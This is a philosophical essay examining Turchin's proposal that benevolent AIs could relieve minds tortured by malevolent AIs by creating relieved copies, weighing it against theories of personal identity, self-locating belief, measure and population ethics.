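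Turchin replied that the commenter was using a theory of identity that is not copy-friendly, "which is reasonable but has other consequences". He also told another reader that he did not completely endorse the copy-friendly theory himself. His reply gives the commenter no reason to change theories, and his view of the teletransporter strengthens the objection. He argues that the traveller already knows all the facts, and that her choice depends on her goals and on how she treats her own identity. She should go if she has to save her children on Mars, but perhaps not for a holiday. By this standard, a sufferer who regards her copies as strangers isn't making a mistake, and the rescue gives her nothing she wants.

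In *Forever and Again*, Turchin grants that someone who requires causal continuity, as the commenter does, can accept survival in many-worlds branches, because each branch follows smoothly from the same earlier state. Copies in distant regions of space don't qualify. A rescuer in another branch might therefore satisfy the commenter's theory if that branch split off after the pain began, since the pain would have left effects there for the AI to work from. A branch that split off earlier would contain no effects of the pain.

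### Do the danger and the cure stand or fall together?

The other consequence is that if the copy-friendly theory is false, a malevolent AI couldn't resurrect anyone to torture them. Turchin bases his main defence of the theory on this, arguing that if an AI can resurrect people to torture them, copying can also rescue them.

Turchin concludes that s-risks are a problem only if identity depends on memory, and in that case the rescue is possible too. He supports this by going through the alternatives. If nobody persists from one moment to the next (empty individualism), whoever suffers later is someone else. If each person depends on one continuous consciousness (closed individualism), death is final and hostile resurrection is impossible. If all minds are really one (open individualism), happy moments anywhere can dilute the painful ones. If people have souls, there is probably also a God,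 who might be benevolent and could prevent the worst.

This reasoning addresses only a person's fear for herself. People who burned to death in the past suffered without being resurrected. If nobody persists over time, the mind being tortured next year will still be in pain, even though it won't be me.

A malevolent AI that had held its victims from the start would not need to resurrect them. It could create new minds to torture, or upload a living person by replacing her neurons one at a time without interrupting her experience. Turchin assumes that most victims of malevolent AIs are digital minds, and he points out that they have almost no chance of escaping through death. Each step of the simulation causes the next, so on a causal view of identity, a captive digital mind can remain the same person over time. On that view, the copies whose suffering is relieved in other universes would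 be different people.

Resurrection can include a causal link between the original person and the copy. *Digital Immortality* (Turchin, 2018) proposes that a future AI could rebuild a dead person from the informational traces of her life. Her life produced those traces, and they make the copy resemble her, much as the radio signal does in the teletransporter. Someone who accepts the teletransporter may therefore have to accept that a malevolent AI could bring her back to torture her, while denying that an AI in another universe could rescue her. A benevolent AI with the same records could also resurrect her, but it would have no record of the torture, so it could not continue her life from that point.

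The main theories give these answers:

| Theory | Could a malevolent AI resurrect someone from records? | Could it keep torturing a mind it has held from the start? | Could an AI with no link to the victim continue her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin's memory criterion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Psychological continuity through any reliable cause | Yes | Yes | No |
| Psychological continuity through ordinary causes only | No | Yes | No |
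| Physical continuity | No | Yes | No |

Turchin's argument succeeds against one fear, that a malevolent AI with no records of a person might still resurrect her by generating minds at random until one matched. Anyone who believes this could happen to her has to accept that a benevolent AI could rescue her by the same method. Turchin adds that destroying her personal data would not protect her from the malevolent AI. On a causal view of identity, it would protect her, because without the data the AI could only make a stranger who resembled her.

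## Should a mind in pain expect to be rescued?

Suppose the memory criterion is right, and a relieved copy in another universe is a successor of the woman in the fire. She then has 1,000 successors who feel relief and one who is still burning. Turchin concludes that she should be about 99.9 per cent confident of relief. The best-known argument for dividing confidence equally among copies concerns a villain called Dr. Evil.

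### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines that Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a battlestation on the moon. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put it in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, and both are reading the message. The Force will torture Dup if he does not surrender within ten minutes.

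Elga thinks Dr. Evil should surrender, because he should consider himself equally likely to be Dup or Dr. Evil. Both remember growing up as an evil mastermind. Elga's general rule, Indifference, is that a person should divide their credence (degree of belief) equally among all the observers they might be, if those observers are in indistinguishable states and in the same possible world. If the rule also applied across possible worlds, everyone would have to give equal credence to being a brain in a vat.

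To argue for the rule, Elga describes researchers who duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps. They also toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads, which makes no difference to the copying. Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Each could be Al or the duplicate, and the coin could have landed either way, so there are four possibilities. Elga makes three claims about what a man who wakes should think:

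1. The probability of heads is 10 per cent.
2. It would still be 10 per cent if he learned that he was Al.
3. It would still be 10 per cent if he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

The second claim makes "tails and Al" nine times as likely as "heads and Al", and the third makes "tails and duplicate" nine times as likely as "heads and Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, at 45 per cent each. "Heads and Al" gets 5 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for "heads and duplicate". Adding the two Al possibilities, the man should be 50 per cent confident that he is Al.

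Elga defends the third claim with a variation in which only one man wakes. If the coin lands heads, the researchers wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma. If it lands tails, they do the reverse. Al knew before he went to sleep that someone would wake up feeling just like this, so in Elga's view the man who wakes has learned nothing about the coin. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads. But the duplicate would conclude the same thing if he woke, and the coin lands tails nine times out of ten, so the conclusion would usually be wrong.

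On Elga's view, Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state as his own and each due to be tortured if it surrendered. He would then think he was probably one of those brains, and would refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga finds it uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race".

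### Objections to equal credence

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that this derivation is circular. In the coma case, the man who wakes knows that he is Al if and only if the coin landed heads. What he should think about the coin therefore depends on how likely he already thought it was that he would be Al on waking. If that probability is p, Bayes' theorem gives

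P(heads) = 0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p))

The result is 10 per cent if p = 0.5, as Elga claims, but 50 per cent if p = 0.9. The third claim is therefore true only if Al and the duplicate were equally likely to begin with, which is what Elga set out to prove.

Elga replied by email that the third claim could be a premise without a defence if it is plausible in its own right. Azhar and colleagues agree that this would remove the circularity, but they find the claim plausible only if one already accepts Indifference. They still think equal credence is a reasonable default when there is no reason to favour either possibility, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture enough.

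In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), Weatherson rejects even the default, arguing from the difference between risk and uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because he doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each slot the same probability. A nuclear attack on an American city this century is a matter of uncertainty, because nobody has comparable grounds for giving it a definite probability. Weatherson thinks that someone who doesn't know which duplicate he is also faces uncertainty. He can treat the possibilities alike by giving each the same range of probabilities, such as 20 to 80 per cent or even 0 to 100, without giving each exactly 50.

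He also argues that Al's coin can lose its definite probability. Suppose Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back, and Jane, who knows nothing about horses, hears that he has won. She now knows that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won. Since she has no definite probability for horse two winning, she may no longer have one for the die landing on two. Similarly, the man who wakes knows that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, so his probability for heads need not stay at 10 per cent.

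Weatherson's other objection is that equal credence leads to incoherence when there are infinitely many duplicates. In one of his examples, Dr. Evil has made infinitely many numbered copies of a woman called Morgan. If she gives every number the same probability, each must get zero, although she is certain to have one of them. Dr. Evil also makes the copies immortal and wipes their memories every 50 years, and each copy carries a count of its wipes. Morgan wonders whether her copy number is at least as large as her wipe count. If she learned her copy number, she would be certain that it wasn't, because only finitely many wipe counts would be small enough. If she learned her wipe count instead, she would be certain that it was. Turchin's multiverse also contains infinitely many copies of everyone, so his ratios need some way of comparing infinite groups.

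The mere possibility of infinitely many copies is enough to give Odysseus two conflicting estimates of his chance of being tortured. In another example, Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he releases him, makes two duplicates of him as he was before the roll, and rolls once for both. Each further escape doubles the size of the next group, and the game ends when a group is tortured. Going by the die, each man has a one in six chance of torture. But whenever the game ends, more than half of all the men have been tortured (1 of 1 after one roll, 2 of 3 after two, 4 of 7 after three), so Odysseus gets a higher estimate if he counts the men.

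### From where she is to what comes next

Despite these objections, equal credence gives some support to the first version of the rescue, in which the benevolent AI copies the agony itself, so that 1,001 minds share it. If all the regions of Turchin's multiverse belong to one possible world, Indifference applies directly, and a sufferer who knows about the arrangement should be 1000/1001 confident that she is one of the benevolent AI's copies, who are about to feel relief.

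A sufferer may doubt that any such AI exists, and she can't use Elga's rule to compare a world that contains one with a world that doesn't. Suppose she initially gives the AI a 10 per cent chance of existing. Under SSA alone, with only minds in her exact state in the reference class, her chance of relief is still about 10 per cent. SIA would raise it to about 99 per cent, because the world with the AI contains 1,001 minds in her state and the world without it contains only one. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, argues that SIA is the better rule.

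In the revised version, the AI makes no copies of the painful moment, so SIA gives the sufferer no such reason to expect rescue. Indifference also doesn't apply, because only one mind is in her state. Her successors aren't in indistinguishable states either, because each can immediately tell whether it is still in pain. The AI could restore the uncertainty by starting each rescue copy with one more moment of the same agony, but the revision was meant to avoid that.

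Turchin cites work by the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosopher Charles Sebens in support. They use self-locating uncertainty to derive the probabilities of quantum mechanics in the many-worlds interpretation. But as Azhar and colleagues note, Carroll and Sebens see this as an application of Elga's principle. Their work therefore concerns observers who don't know which copy they already are, like Captain Kirk with his eyes shut.

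The revised version needs a separate principle about anticipation. Yudkowsky (2009) states it for a simple case in *The Anthropic Trilemma*. If one of a person's future selves will see red and another will see green, it seems the person should expect each colour with 50 per cent probability. Turchin extends this to any number of successors, weighted by their measure.

It is hard to say what this is a probability of. Bostrom's prisoners don't know which cells they are in, but a jailer could tell them. The sufferer may already know everything about her successors, including how many will feel relief, so nobody could tell her anything that would settle which of them she will be. A commenter on *The Anthropic Trilemma* suggests that there may be no meaningful way to ask this, because "I will be all of them". On that view, she should be certain of both relief and pain.

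Betting gives the principle some support. If the sufferer bets on relief at even odds and every successor settles the bet, 1,000 of them win and one loses. Betting as if relief were 99.9 per cent likely would therefore serve her successors well as a group. But this is a reason to bet that way only if she wants the group to do well, and the one still in pain is as much her successor as the others are.

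A defender could also try to extend Indifference from identical moments to different ones through a long series of moments, each less painful than the last by too little to notice. Weatherson describes a similar series of 1,000 duplicates in coloured rooms. Each room looks the same as the next, but the colours run gradually from green through blue, red and yellow back to green. If every neighbouring pair deserved equal credence, a woman who could see green walls would have to think she was as likely to be in the red room as in a green one. Weatherson suggests that Elga could avoid this by treating two states as alike only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same states. That change would also prevent a defender from using the series to extend Indifference from agony to relief.

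### Winning the lottery by copying

Yudkowsky uses a lottery to show how strange the principle of anticipation is. A player who runs as a computer program buys a ticket with a one in a billion chance of winning. The draw depends on a quantum event, so every ticket wins in some branch. The player pauses the program before the draw. In the branch where the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of the player, wakes them for ten seconds to enjoy the news, and then merges them into one. In the branches where the ticket loses, it wakes the player without making copies.

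The winning branches have a total weight of one in a billion and contain a trillion copies, which gives them a measure of 1,000. The losing branches have a measure of almost 1. The player should therefore be 1000/1001 confident of waking up to a win, which equals the sufferer's chance of relief in Turchin's procedure.

Yudkowsky considers five responses, all of which he finds unsatisfactory or incomplete:

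- **Accept the result.** People could then steer their own experience into whichever branches they liked by spending computing power, and nobody else would notice anything unusual.
- **Expect to have won after five seconds but to have lost after fifteen.** Bostrom suggested this, but it violates the ordinary rules of probability. Nobody who wins goes on to lose, so a player who is 99.9 per cent confident of having won at five seconds should be just as confident at fifteen.
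- **Give up anticipation.** There would then be no sense in which a person could expect to wake up tomorrow as herself rather than as Britney Spears.
- **Deny that extra copies add weight.** But in a universe large enough to contain every experience somewhere, ordinary experiences would then weigh no more than those of brains formed by chance. The player could also get round this by giving each copy a slightly different view and making it forget the difference before the merger.
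- **Treat copies like quantum branches.** When a quantum branch splits, its parts have the same total weight as the original, so making a trillion branches and merging them again would gain the player nothing. But Yudkowsky knows of no similar rule for copies of a computer program.

The rescue depends on the first response, because the rescuer too is supposed to change what a person should expect just by adding copies elsewhere.

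A commenter on *The Anthropic Trilemma* tries to avoid the problem by taking the events in order. The branches split first, so the player has a one in a billion chance of winning, and the later copying only divides that chance among the winning copies. Turchin can't easily use this solution. The program is paused during the draw, so nobody experiences the moment between the split and the copying. The player's next experience is waking, and a trillion copies in the winning branch have it. By the memory criterion, they are all direct successors of the player before the draw. To count the branches first, Turchin would have to let the physical history between two experiences affect the odds, but a copy in another universe can continue the sufferer's life only if that history doesn't matter.

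If the AI merged the minds it had saved, Bostrom's suggestion would imply that the sufferer should expect relief in the next second and agony a minute later, even though no one would ever go from relief back to agony. The AI could avoid this by never merging them, but it would then need enough computing power to keep every copy running. Another commenter points out that the lottery player could do the same and spend the winnings on keeping all the copies running.

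*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I*, a forum post from 2011, replaces the question of what the player should expect with the question of whether the player would trade a chocolate bar now for two that certain copies would get later. Its author finds his own intuitions inconsistent. Before the draw, he would refuse any trade that yields chocolate only if he wins. After the copying, but before he learns the result, he would accept one. His earlier self would therefore give up chocolate to stop his later self from trading, which lets a clever trader take chocolate from him for nothing.

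### Do more copies mean more measure?

Even if a mind should expect experiences in proportion to their measure, that measure may not be proportional to the number of copies. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the Ebborians, imaginary creatures whose brains are flat sheets that can split down their thickness into two thinner brains. If each half has its own experience, did the original brain, being twice as thick, already have twice as much experience as either half? The same question arises for a program that runs on three processors at once.

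If redundancy does add weight, a malevolent AI could match a thousand rescue copies without making more copies of its victim, by running the same painful mind on a thousand processors. Turchin adds that a mind that uses more energy might also count for more, because one could think of it as many low-energy minds running in parallel. If copying isn't enough, he suggests using more energy, making more slightly different versions of each mind, or finding experiences that are "brighter" and so have more measure.

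A computer's speed raises a similar problem. A slow computer might take an hour to produce one second of experience. If measure is proportional to clock time, that second counts 3,600 times as much as one computed in a second. If measure is proportional to the amount of experience, as Bostrom's way of dividing up observer-moments implies, the speed makes no difference.

The choice of rule can completely change the sufferer's prospects. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 rescue copies in a quantum world with a tenth of the weight of the sufferer's world, and each copy uses a hundredth of the energy that the sufferer uses.

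| Rule for measure | Relieved to painful | Chance of relief |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 |
| Number of copies × weight of their world | 100 to 1 | 0.990 |
| Energy used × weight of the world | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Identical copies count as one; world weights ignored | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Copies share the weight of their world | 0.1 to 1 | 0.09 |

The last rule applies the quantum pattern to copies of programs, so making more copies has no effect. Benevolent AIs could still improve the sufferer's prospects if the worlds they control have more total weight than those controlled by malevolent AIs, but one copy in each world would do as much good as a thousand.

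The order in which copies arise may also matter. Turchin's figure of 1 in 1,024 for ten steps with one rescue copy each comes from following every split in turn, while counting the final minds gives 1 in 11. In a forum post on surviving an AI catastrophe, Miller and Turchin call the first approach path-dependent and the second state-dependent, and they think both lead to paradoxes. Path-dependence makes the odds depend on a hidden factor that no one could detect by examining the copies. Counting only final states can seem to let people predict facts they have no evidence about.

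Dai, who proposed UDT, describes a case in which the measure of the copies is a poor guide to action (*against UD+ASSA, part 1*, 2007). A mad scientist uploads a prisoner into a computer and throws a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on zero, he makes 90 duplicates of the prisoner. The prisoner must then guess whether the die landed on zero, and if the guess is right, the scientist will support the prisoner's family.

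If the die is quantum, Turchin's method of multiplying copies by weight gives the worlds where it lands on zero a measure of 91 × 0.1 = 9.1, and the other worlds a measure of 0.9. The prisoner should therefore be 91 per cent confident of zero. But if the family gets its support once in each world where the guess is right, guessing "zero" helps it in only a tenth of the worlds, while guessing "not zero" helps it in nine-tenths. A prisoner who cares about the family should therefore guess "not zero", even though he thinks that guess is probably wrong.

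### Choosing a policy instead of a probability

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, proposes making decisions without self-locating probabilities. The agent chooses the policy with the best result using only her values, the ordinary probabilities of events such as coin tosses, and the fact that her copies will decide as she does. Armstrong extends the method to agents who are not identical, but it is simplest when they are.

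Armstrong's main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers toss a fair coin and put a woman to sleep. If the coin lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes. Armstrong instead asks how much she should pay, each time she wakes, for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails.

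Let the price be x. If she cares about the total gain to all her awakenings, tails brings in 2(1 − x) and heads loses x, so the average result is 1 − 3x/2 and she should buy at any price below 67p. If she cares about the average gain per awakening, tails brings in 1 − x, so the average result is 1/2 − x and she should pay no more than 50p. The two versions of the woman agree on every fact about the experiment, but they value their other awakenings differently, which affects their bets in the same way as a disagreement about probability.

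The price a selfish woman will pay also depends on whom she counts as herself. Armstrong finds that she pays up to 67p if she cares only about one physically continuous person, but may stop at 50p if she also cares about a psychologically identical replacement. He thinks philosophers should work out a useful notion of identity from people's preferences, instead of deriving preferences from a theory of identity.

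The same point applies to the rescue. Suppose an AI tells a patient in agony that it will shortly make 1,000 relieved copies of her while the original goes on suffering. It offers to cut the original's pain from 100 units to 50, but each copy would then feel 1 unit of pain. By Turchin's reasoning she should refuse, because the deal would raise her expected pain from about 0.1 units to about 1.05. With the same correct beliefs about what will happen, a patient who cares only about the body she has now should accept, as should one who cares most about preventing the worst pain.

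On this approach, Turchin's figure of 99.9 per cent comes from giving every successor equal weight, and making more copies doesn't change any further fact about the sufferer. The AI still has to decide whether the copies are worth making, and it does this by comparing the whole outcome in which one mind is still in pain with the one in which that mind is still in pain and 1,000 relieved minds exist elsewhere.

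Turchin accepts that UDT and related theories may give a different result from his. He replies that someone in agony has almost no choices to make and wants only her own suffering to stop, because she lacks the mental energy to be a universal altruist. This is a reasonable description of a person in agony, but it doesn't provide the missing probability. Armstrong's theory can't guide her if she has nothing to decide.

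Many people would find that unsatisfying, because they care about what they will experience next. In a comment on *The Anthropic Trilemma*, a reader who had been thinking about the problem since 1997 asks whether someone who will be tortured in an hour should make as many copies as possible who won't be tortured. The reader says that UDT doesn't use anticipation, but that people express many of their preferences in terms of what they expect to experience, and there is no obvious way to translate those preferences into terms UDT can use. Twelve years later, the reader knew of no significant progress.

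Yudkowsky resists the idea that expectation depends only on what a person cares about. In the discussion of *The Anthropic Trilemma*, he imagines resolving to care only about future selves who win the lottery, and says he would still expect to wake up and see that he had lost. Another commenter answers that people can't choose which successors they care about, because natural selection has largely fixed that. This would explain why the resolution fails, without needing any further fact about which successor a person becomes. It would also give a mind in pain no guidance on whether to expect rescue, since copies in other universes played no part in evolution.

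### Turchin's 10 to 50 per cent

Turchin gives the rescue a 10 to 50 per cent chance of working, which allows for much of this doubt. If a sufferer is 30 per cent confident in the philosophy, ten equally weighted rescue copies give her about a 27 per cent chance of relief, and a thousand give her just under 30 per cent. A million would add almost nothing, because extra computing power doesn't make the philosophy more likely to be true.

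His range also requires quite high confidence in each step. The rescue works only if copies are successors, expectation follows measure, measure follows the number of copies, and benevolent AIs make enough of them. If these four claims are independent and equally likely, each must have a probability of about 56 per cent for the rescue to have a 10 per cent chance, and about 84 per cent for it to have a 50 per cent chance. If each claim is as likely as not, the rescue has about a 6 per cent chance.

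A sufferer who shares Armstrong's view can't fill in the second of these figures. On that view, the weight she gives each successor expresses what she cares about, and no hidden fact about her future could make it right or wrong.

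## Does the rescue make anything better?

Even if a woman in agony should expect relief, a benevolent AI still has to decide whether improving her prospects is worth the computing power. The rescue removes none of her pain and adds other minds, and theories of value disagree sharply about whether that is an improvement.

### Scoring ten painful moments

Suppose a malevolent AI tortures a woman for ten moments and then lets her die. Each painful moment is worth −100. A benevolent AI makes 1,000 rescue copies for each of these moments, and every copy lives for 1,000 happy moments worth +1 each. In the first version of the rescue, the benevolent AI also makes 1,000 copies of each moment of agony. For comparison, the last column shows what happens if the benevolent AI ignores the woman and creates 10,000 happy strangers instead. Nobody else exists.

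| | No rescue | First version | Revised version | Happy strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painful moments | 10 | 10,010 | 10 | 10 |
| Happy moments | 0 | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Total value | −1,000 | 8,999,000 | 9,999,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Average value per moment | −100 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On a total view, the best outcome is the one with the highest sum of wellbeing. The first version multiplies the painful moments by 1,001, but it is still far better than doing nothing, because each copied moment of agony leads to a happy life that adds ten times as much value as the agony subtracts. If the happy lives were shorter than 100 moments, the first version would make things worse. The revised version is better than the first because it avoids a million units of pain, but it is only as good as creating happy strangers.

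If only suffering counts, the revised version makes nothing better. The score is −1,000 with or without it, and the first version lowers the score to −1,001,000.

An average view seems more favourable because ten bad moments hardly affect the average of ten million good ones, but the result depends on who else exists. If everyone else's moments average +2, adding rescued lives at +1 lowers the overall average. If everyone else's moments average −100, an AI can raise the overall average by creating minds that suffer at −50. In an infinite multiverse, the average is undefined until someone specifies how to calculate it.

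None of these views makes the rescue better than creating happy strangers. A theory can do so only if it gives weight to what the woman herself can expect. By Turchin's arithmetic, if the AI makes the revised copies, the expected value of her next moment is (1,000 × 1 − 100)/1,001, or about 0.9. If it makes strangers instead, the value is −100, the same as if it did nothing.

### Why not make happy strangers?

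Readers of *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty* soon raised this problem. One wrote that the plan could at best "dilute" pain by adding similar but somewhat happier copies. The reader said this would count as a gain only under a strange moral theory, a kind of average utilitarianism that also gives weight to identity. Another called the plan an algorithmic trick without ethical value. If good lives can outweigh the agony, any good lives can do so, and an AI could choose happier ones than those that begin with a memory of torture.

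Turchin first answered that relief is itself intense happiness, and that for someone in agony, the moment the pain vanishes would be the happiest of all. If that first moment is worth +50 instead of +1, the revised version gains 490,000 units in the example, or about 5 per cent. The critic replied that an AI could give strangers the same joy by making them believe they had just escaped suffering. Turchin responded that if nothing connects a person's moments, creating happy strangers also dilutes past pain. Turchin thereby conceded that the rescue is better than creating happy strangers only if it matters whose relief it is.

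In ordinary life, it seems to matter whether the person who suffers is also the one who benefits. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* gives the example of a visit to the dentist, which is unpleasant but sensible because it spares the patient something worse later. The patient would not be consoled to learn that the visit had spared a stranger's teeth instead. If a rescue copy really continues the woman's life, her relief can make up for her pain in a way that a stranger's happiness can't, but on most theories of personal identity the copy is a different person.

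The philosopher Elliott Thornley considers a similar choice involving Tut, a person from the past. Someone can create either a person who may count as Tut resuming his life, or Bukayo, an entirely new person whose life would be slightly better. On a total view, creating Bukayo is better. On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some threshold, so the answer depends on whether Tut's life really resumes. If it does, creating the continuation of Tut is better.

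With a threshold of 200, a happy stranger whose life is worth 1,000 would add only 800. A rescue copy that resumes the woman's life adds the full 1,000, because the threshold has already been subtracted once for her life. This gives an AI a reason to prefer a rescue copy to a stranger, but perhaps only for one copy. If a thousand copies can't all resume the same life, the other 999 are new people, and each adds only 800.

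Turchin's second answer was that total utilitarianism was not designed to account for how long pain lasts. It counts ten seconds of pain ten times as much as one, but adds no extra badness when those seconds follow one another in the same mind. The malevolent AI's victim still goes through all ten seconds in order, though, so duration helps Turchin's case only if the victim's other likely futures matter too.

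Another critic compared the first version to having children in order to abuse them and then stop. The parent could argue that in an infinite universe, many children already suffer such abuse from parents who won't stop. Each of those children, the argument goes, now has some chance of being one of this parent's and so can hope the abuse will end. The critic thought nobody should accept this excuse from a parent, and saw no reason to accept it from an AI.

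Turchin agreed that this was a problem and offered the revised version as the solution. He compared it to having healthy children and telling them that their lives used to be terrible but that they are now cured. He granted that lying to children may seem wrong, but pointed out that waking from a nightmare is a relief even though nothing bad really happened. The healthy children don't need the false story, which is meant to make them successors of abused children elsewhere. The critics deny that this helps the abused children.

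### Do exact duplicates count?

The totals in the table depend on the assumption that a thousand copies of an experience are worth a thousand times as much as one. Suppose instead that exact duplicates add nothing, and that the 1,000 rescue copies for each painful moment all live identical lives. Then ten happy lives count instead of 10,000, and the revised version scores 9,000 instead of 9,999,000. The first version also scores 9,000, because the extra copies of the agony no longer count either.

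In *Quantity of Experience*, Bostrom defends Duplication, the view that two brains in the same state have two experiences, against Unification, the view that they have only one. His argument is partly moral. If Unification were true, torturing someone would do no harm as long as an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere. In an infinite universe such a copy almost certainly exists, so nobody could ever cause any pain or pleasure.

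In such a universe, some observers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin, and others get 3.1 by mistake. The reading of 2.7 is evidence for that temperature because far more observers get it when it is correct. If duplicates did not count, the two readings would be about equally common, and scientists could learn nothing from a measurement. Bostrom also finds it odd that a person's brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that occurs nowhere else, and stop at 10:34.

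Dai has the opposite intuition in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. He imagines that humanity is living in a simulation, with 100 identical copies running in step. The organisation that runs the servers is almost out of money. It can keep one copy for certain and shut down the rest, or take a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100 and a 99 per cent chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way, so someone who values every copy equally should be indifferent. Dai prefers to keep one copy for certain, and guesses that most people would agree. He also sees little value in an AI filling the universe with identical copies of one blissful mind.

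A commenter supposes there are 50 more copies, safe on someone else's servers, and then finds the gamble no worse than the certain option. But the same reasoning seems to allow the organisation to turn off all 100 servers and spend the money on fun, since the other 50 copies would survive. The commenter rejects that conclusion and therefore accepts that extra copies do have value.

Bostrom's most persuasive case involves pain, while Dai's involves survival and pleasure. Someone who accepts both intuitions would count every extra copy of an agonizing experience as bad and most extra copies of a happy life as nearly worthless. On this view, the first version of the rescue makes things much worse, and in the revised version, making 1,000 identical copies achieves little more than making one.

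Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively side with Duplication. They propose that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one. They add that the quantity might also depend on how robustly a computer implements the program, or on the weight of the quantum branch in which it runs. The value of a rescue copy would then be as uncertain as its measure.

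The answer may also depend on what welfare is. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) considers copies of an AI that have the same goals and commitments. If welfare consists in fulfilling those commitments, the copies share one set of interests, and deleting one copy need not frustrate those interests as long as another continues. If welfare depends on experience, each copy may count separately. Turchin is concerned with how pain feels, so a defender of the rescue can't easily rely on shared commitments.

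Ignoring duplicates is also hard to reconcile with ordinary reasoning about risk. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* illustrates this with a deliberately wrong version of the many-worlds interpretation, in which an outcome is twice as likely because twice as many identical copies of a person experience it. Anyone who ignored duplicates would then have no reason to prefer a two-thirds chance of a good outcome to a one-third chance. A theory that ignores duplicates therefore needs another way to give likely futures more weight than unlikely ones.

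### Counting each kind of moment once

Timothy Chan, a researcher who previously worked on AI safety, has proposed such a theory, called Markov utilitarianism. It comes closer than the other views to justifying the rescue. Chan starts from prudence, people's concern for their own welfare. A prudent person cares about how she feels now and about each possible next experience in proportion to how likely she is to have it. Chan extends this concern to everyone.

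The theory groups together all observer-moments that feel exactly the same from the inside and counts each such type once. The value of a type t is

V(t) = r(t) + γ Σ P(t → t′) V(t′)

Here r(t) is how good or bad a moment of type t feels, and P(t → t′) is the probability that it continues as a moment of type t′. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later experiences less weight. Reinforcement learning uses the same formula, known as the Bellman equation, to calculate how good it is for an agent to be in a given state. The value of the world is the sum of V(t) over all types.

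Measure matters only because it determines the probabilities. In *Tim Chan's Shortform*, Chan suggests calculating the probability of one kind of successor by dividing its measure by the measure of all successors of the same moment, which is also Turchin's rule. Doubling the number of copies of everything would therefore change nothing.

Chan argues that people would happily give up some of their exact copies in return for a better life, since no copy would notice that the others were missing. A total view can rule out this exchange. It ranks 1,000 identical lives worth 10 each above one life worth 5,000, although anyone living one of the 1,000 lives would rather have the better one. It also ranks one copy suffering through a life worth −5,000 above 1,000 identical copies suffering through lives worth −10 each.

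*What if exact copies don't matter but future experiences still do?* distinguishes small worlds, where people can create or prevent new types of experience, from large worlds, where every type already exists and people can change only what each type is likely to lead to. Chan gives a 30 per cent chance that the actual world is small. Turchin's multiverse is large, so the happy moments in the example exist anyway, and only the prospects of the ten painful types need scoring.

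This example uses γ = 1 and ignores any relieved successors that the woman already has by chance. Without a rescue, her tenth painful moment has a value of −100, because nothing follows it. The ninth has a value of −200, because it leads to the tenth, and so on back to the first, which has a value of −1,000. The ten values sum to −5,500.

In the revised version with 1,000 copies, the tenth moment leads only to happy lives worth 1,000, so its value is −100 + 1,000 = 900. The ninth has a 1,000 in 1,001 chance of leading to a happy life and a 1 in 1,001 chance of leading to the tenth:

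V(9) = −100 + (1,000/1,001) × 1,000 + (1/1,001) × 900 ≈ 899.9

The earlier moments have almost the same value, and the sum is about 9,000. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| What the benevolent AI does | Sum for the ten painful types |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −5,500 |
| Creates happy strangers who remember no earlier moment | −5,500 |
| Revised version, one copy per moment | about 8,200 |
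| Revised version, 1,000 copies per moment | about 9,000 |
| First version, 1,000 copies per moment | about 8,200 |

The rescue finally does better than the strangers because only the rescue copies change what the woman's moments lead to. Most of the gain comes from the first copy, and the other 999 add about 6 per cent.

The first version scores lower because it reduces the first painful moment's chance of relief. Each of the AI's 1,000 copies of the second painful moment remembers the first, so by Turchin's memory criterion they are all successors of the first. The first moment then has 1,000 relieved successors and 1,001 painful ones, and its chance of relief is about a half instead of 0.999. The extra agony itself doesn't lower the score, because exact copies of an agony belong to one type.

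The copies also endanger people who are not yet in pain. Suppose 1,000 happy versions of the woman elsewhere share her last moment before the torture. Her chance of going on to agony is then 1 in 1,001. When the rescuing AI adds 1,000 copies of the first painful moment, that chance rises to about a half. A malevolent AI that wanted to capture her would add the same copies.

Chan's theory also has the drawback of implying that, in a large world, creating a thousand minds in agony does no harm if they remember nothing and have no future, because their type of experience already exists and no earlier moment leads to it. Bostrom's objection to Unification applies fully here. The theory handles ordinary torture better. It counts such torture as bad because being tortured makes the victim's earlier moments more likely to lead to pain.

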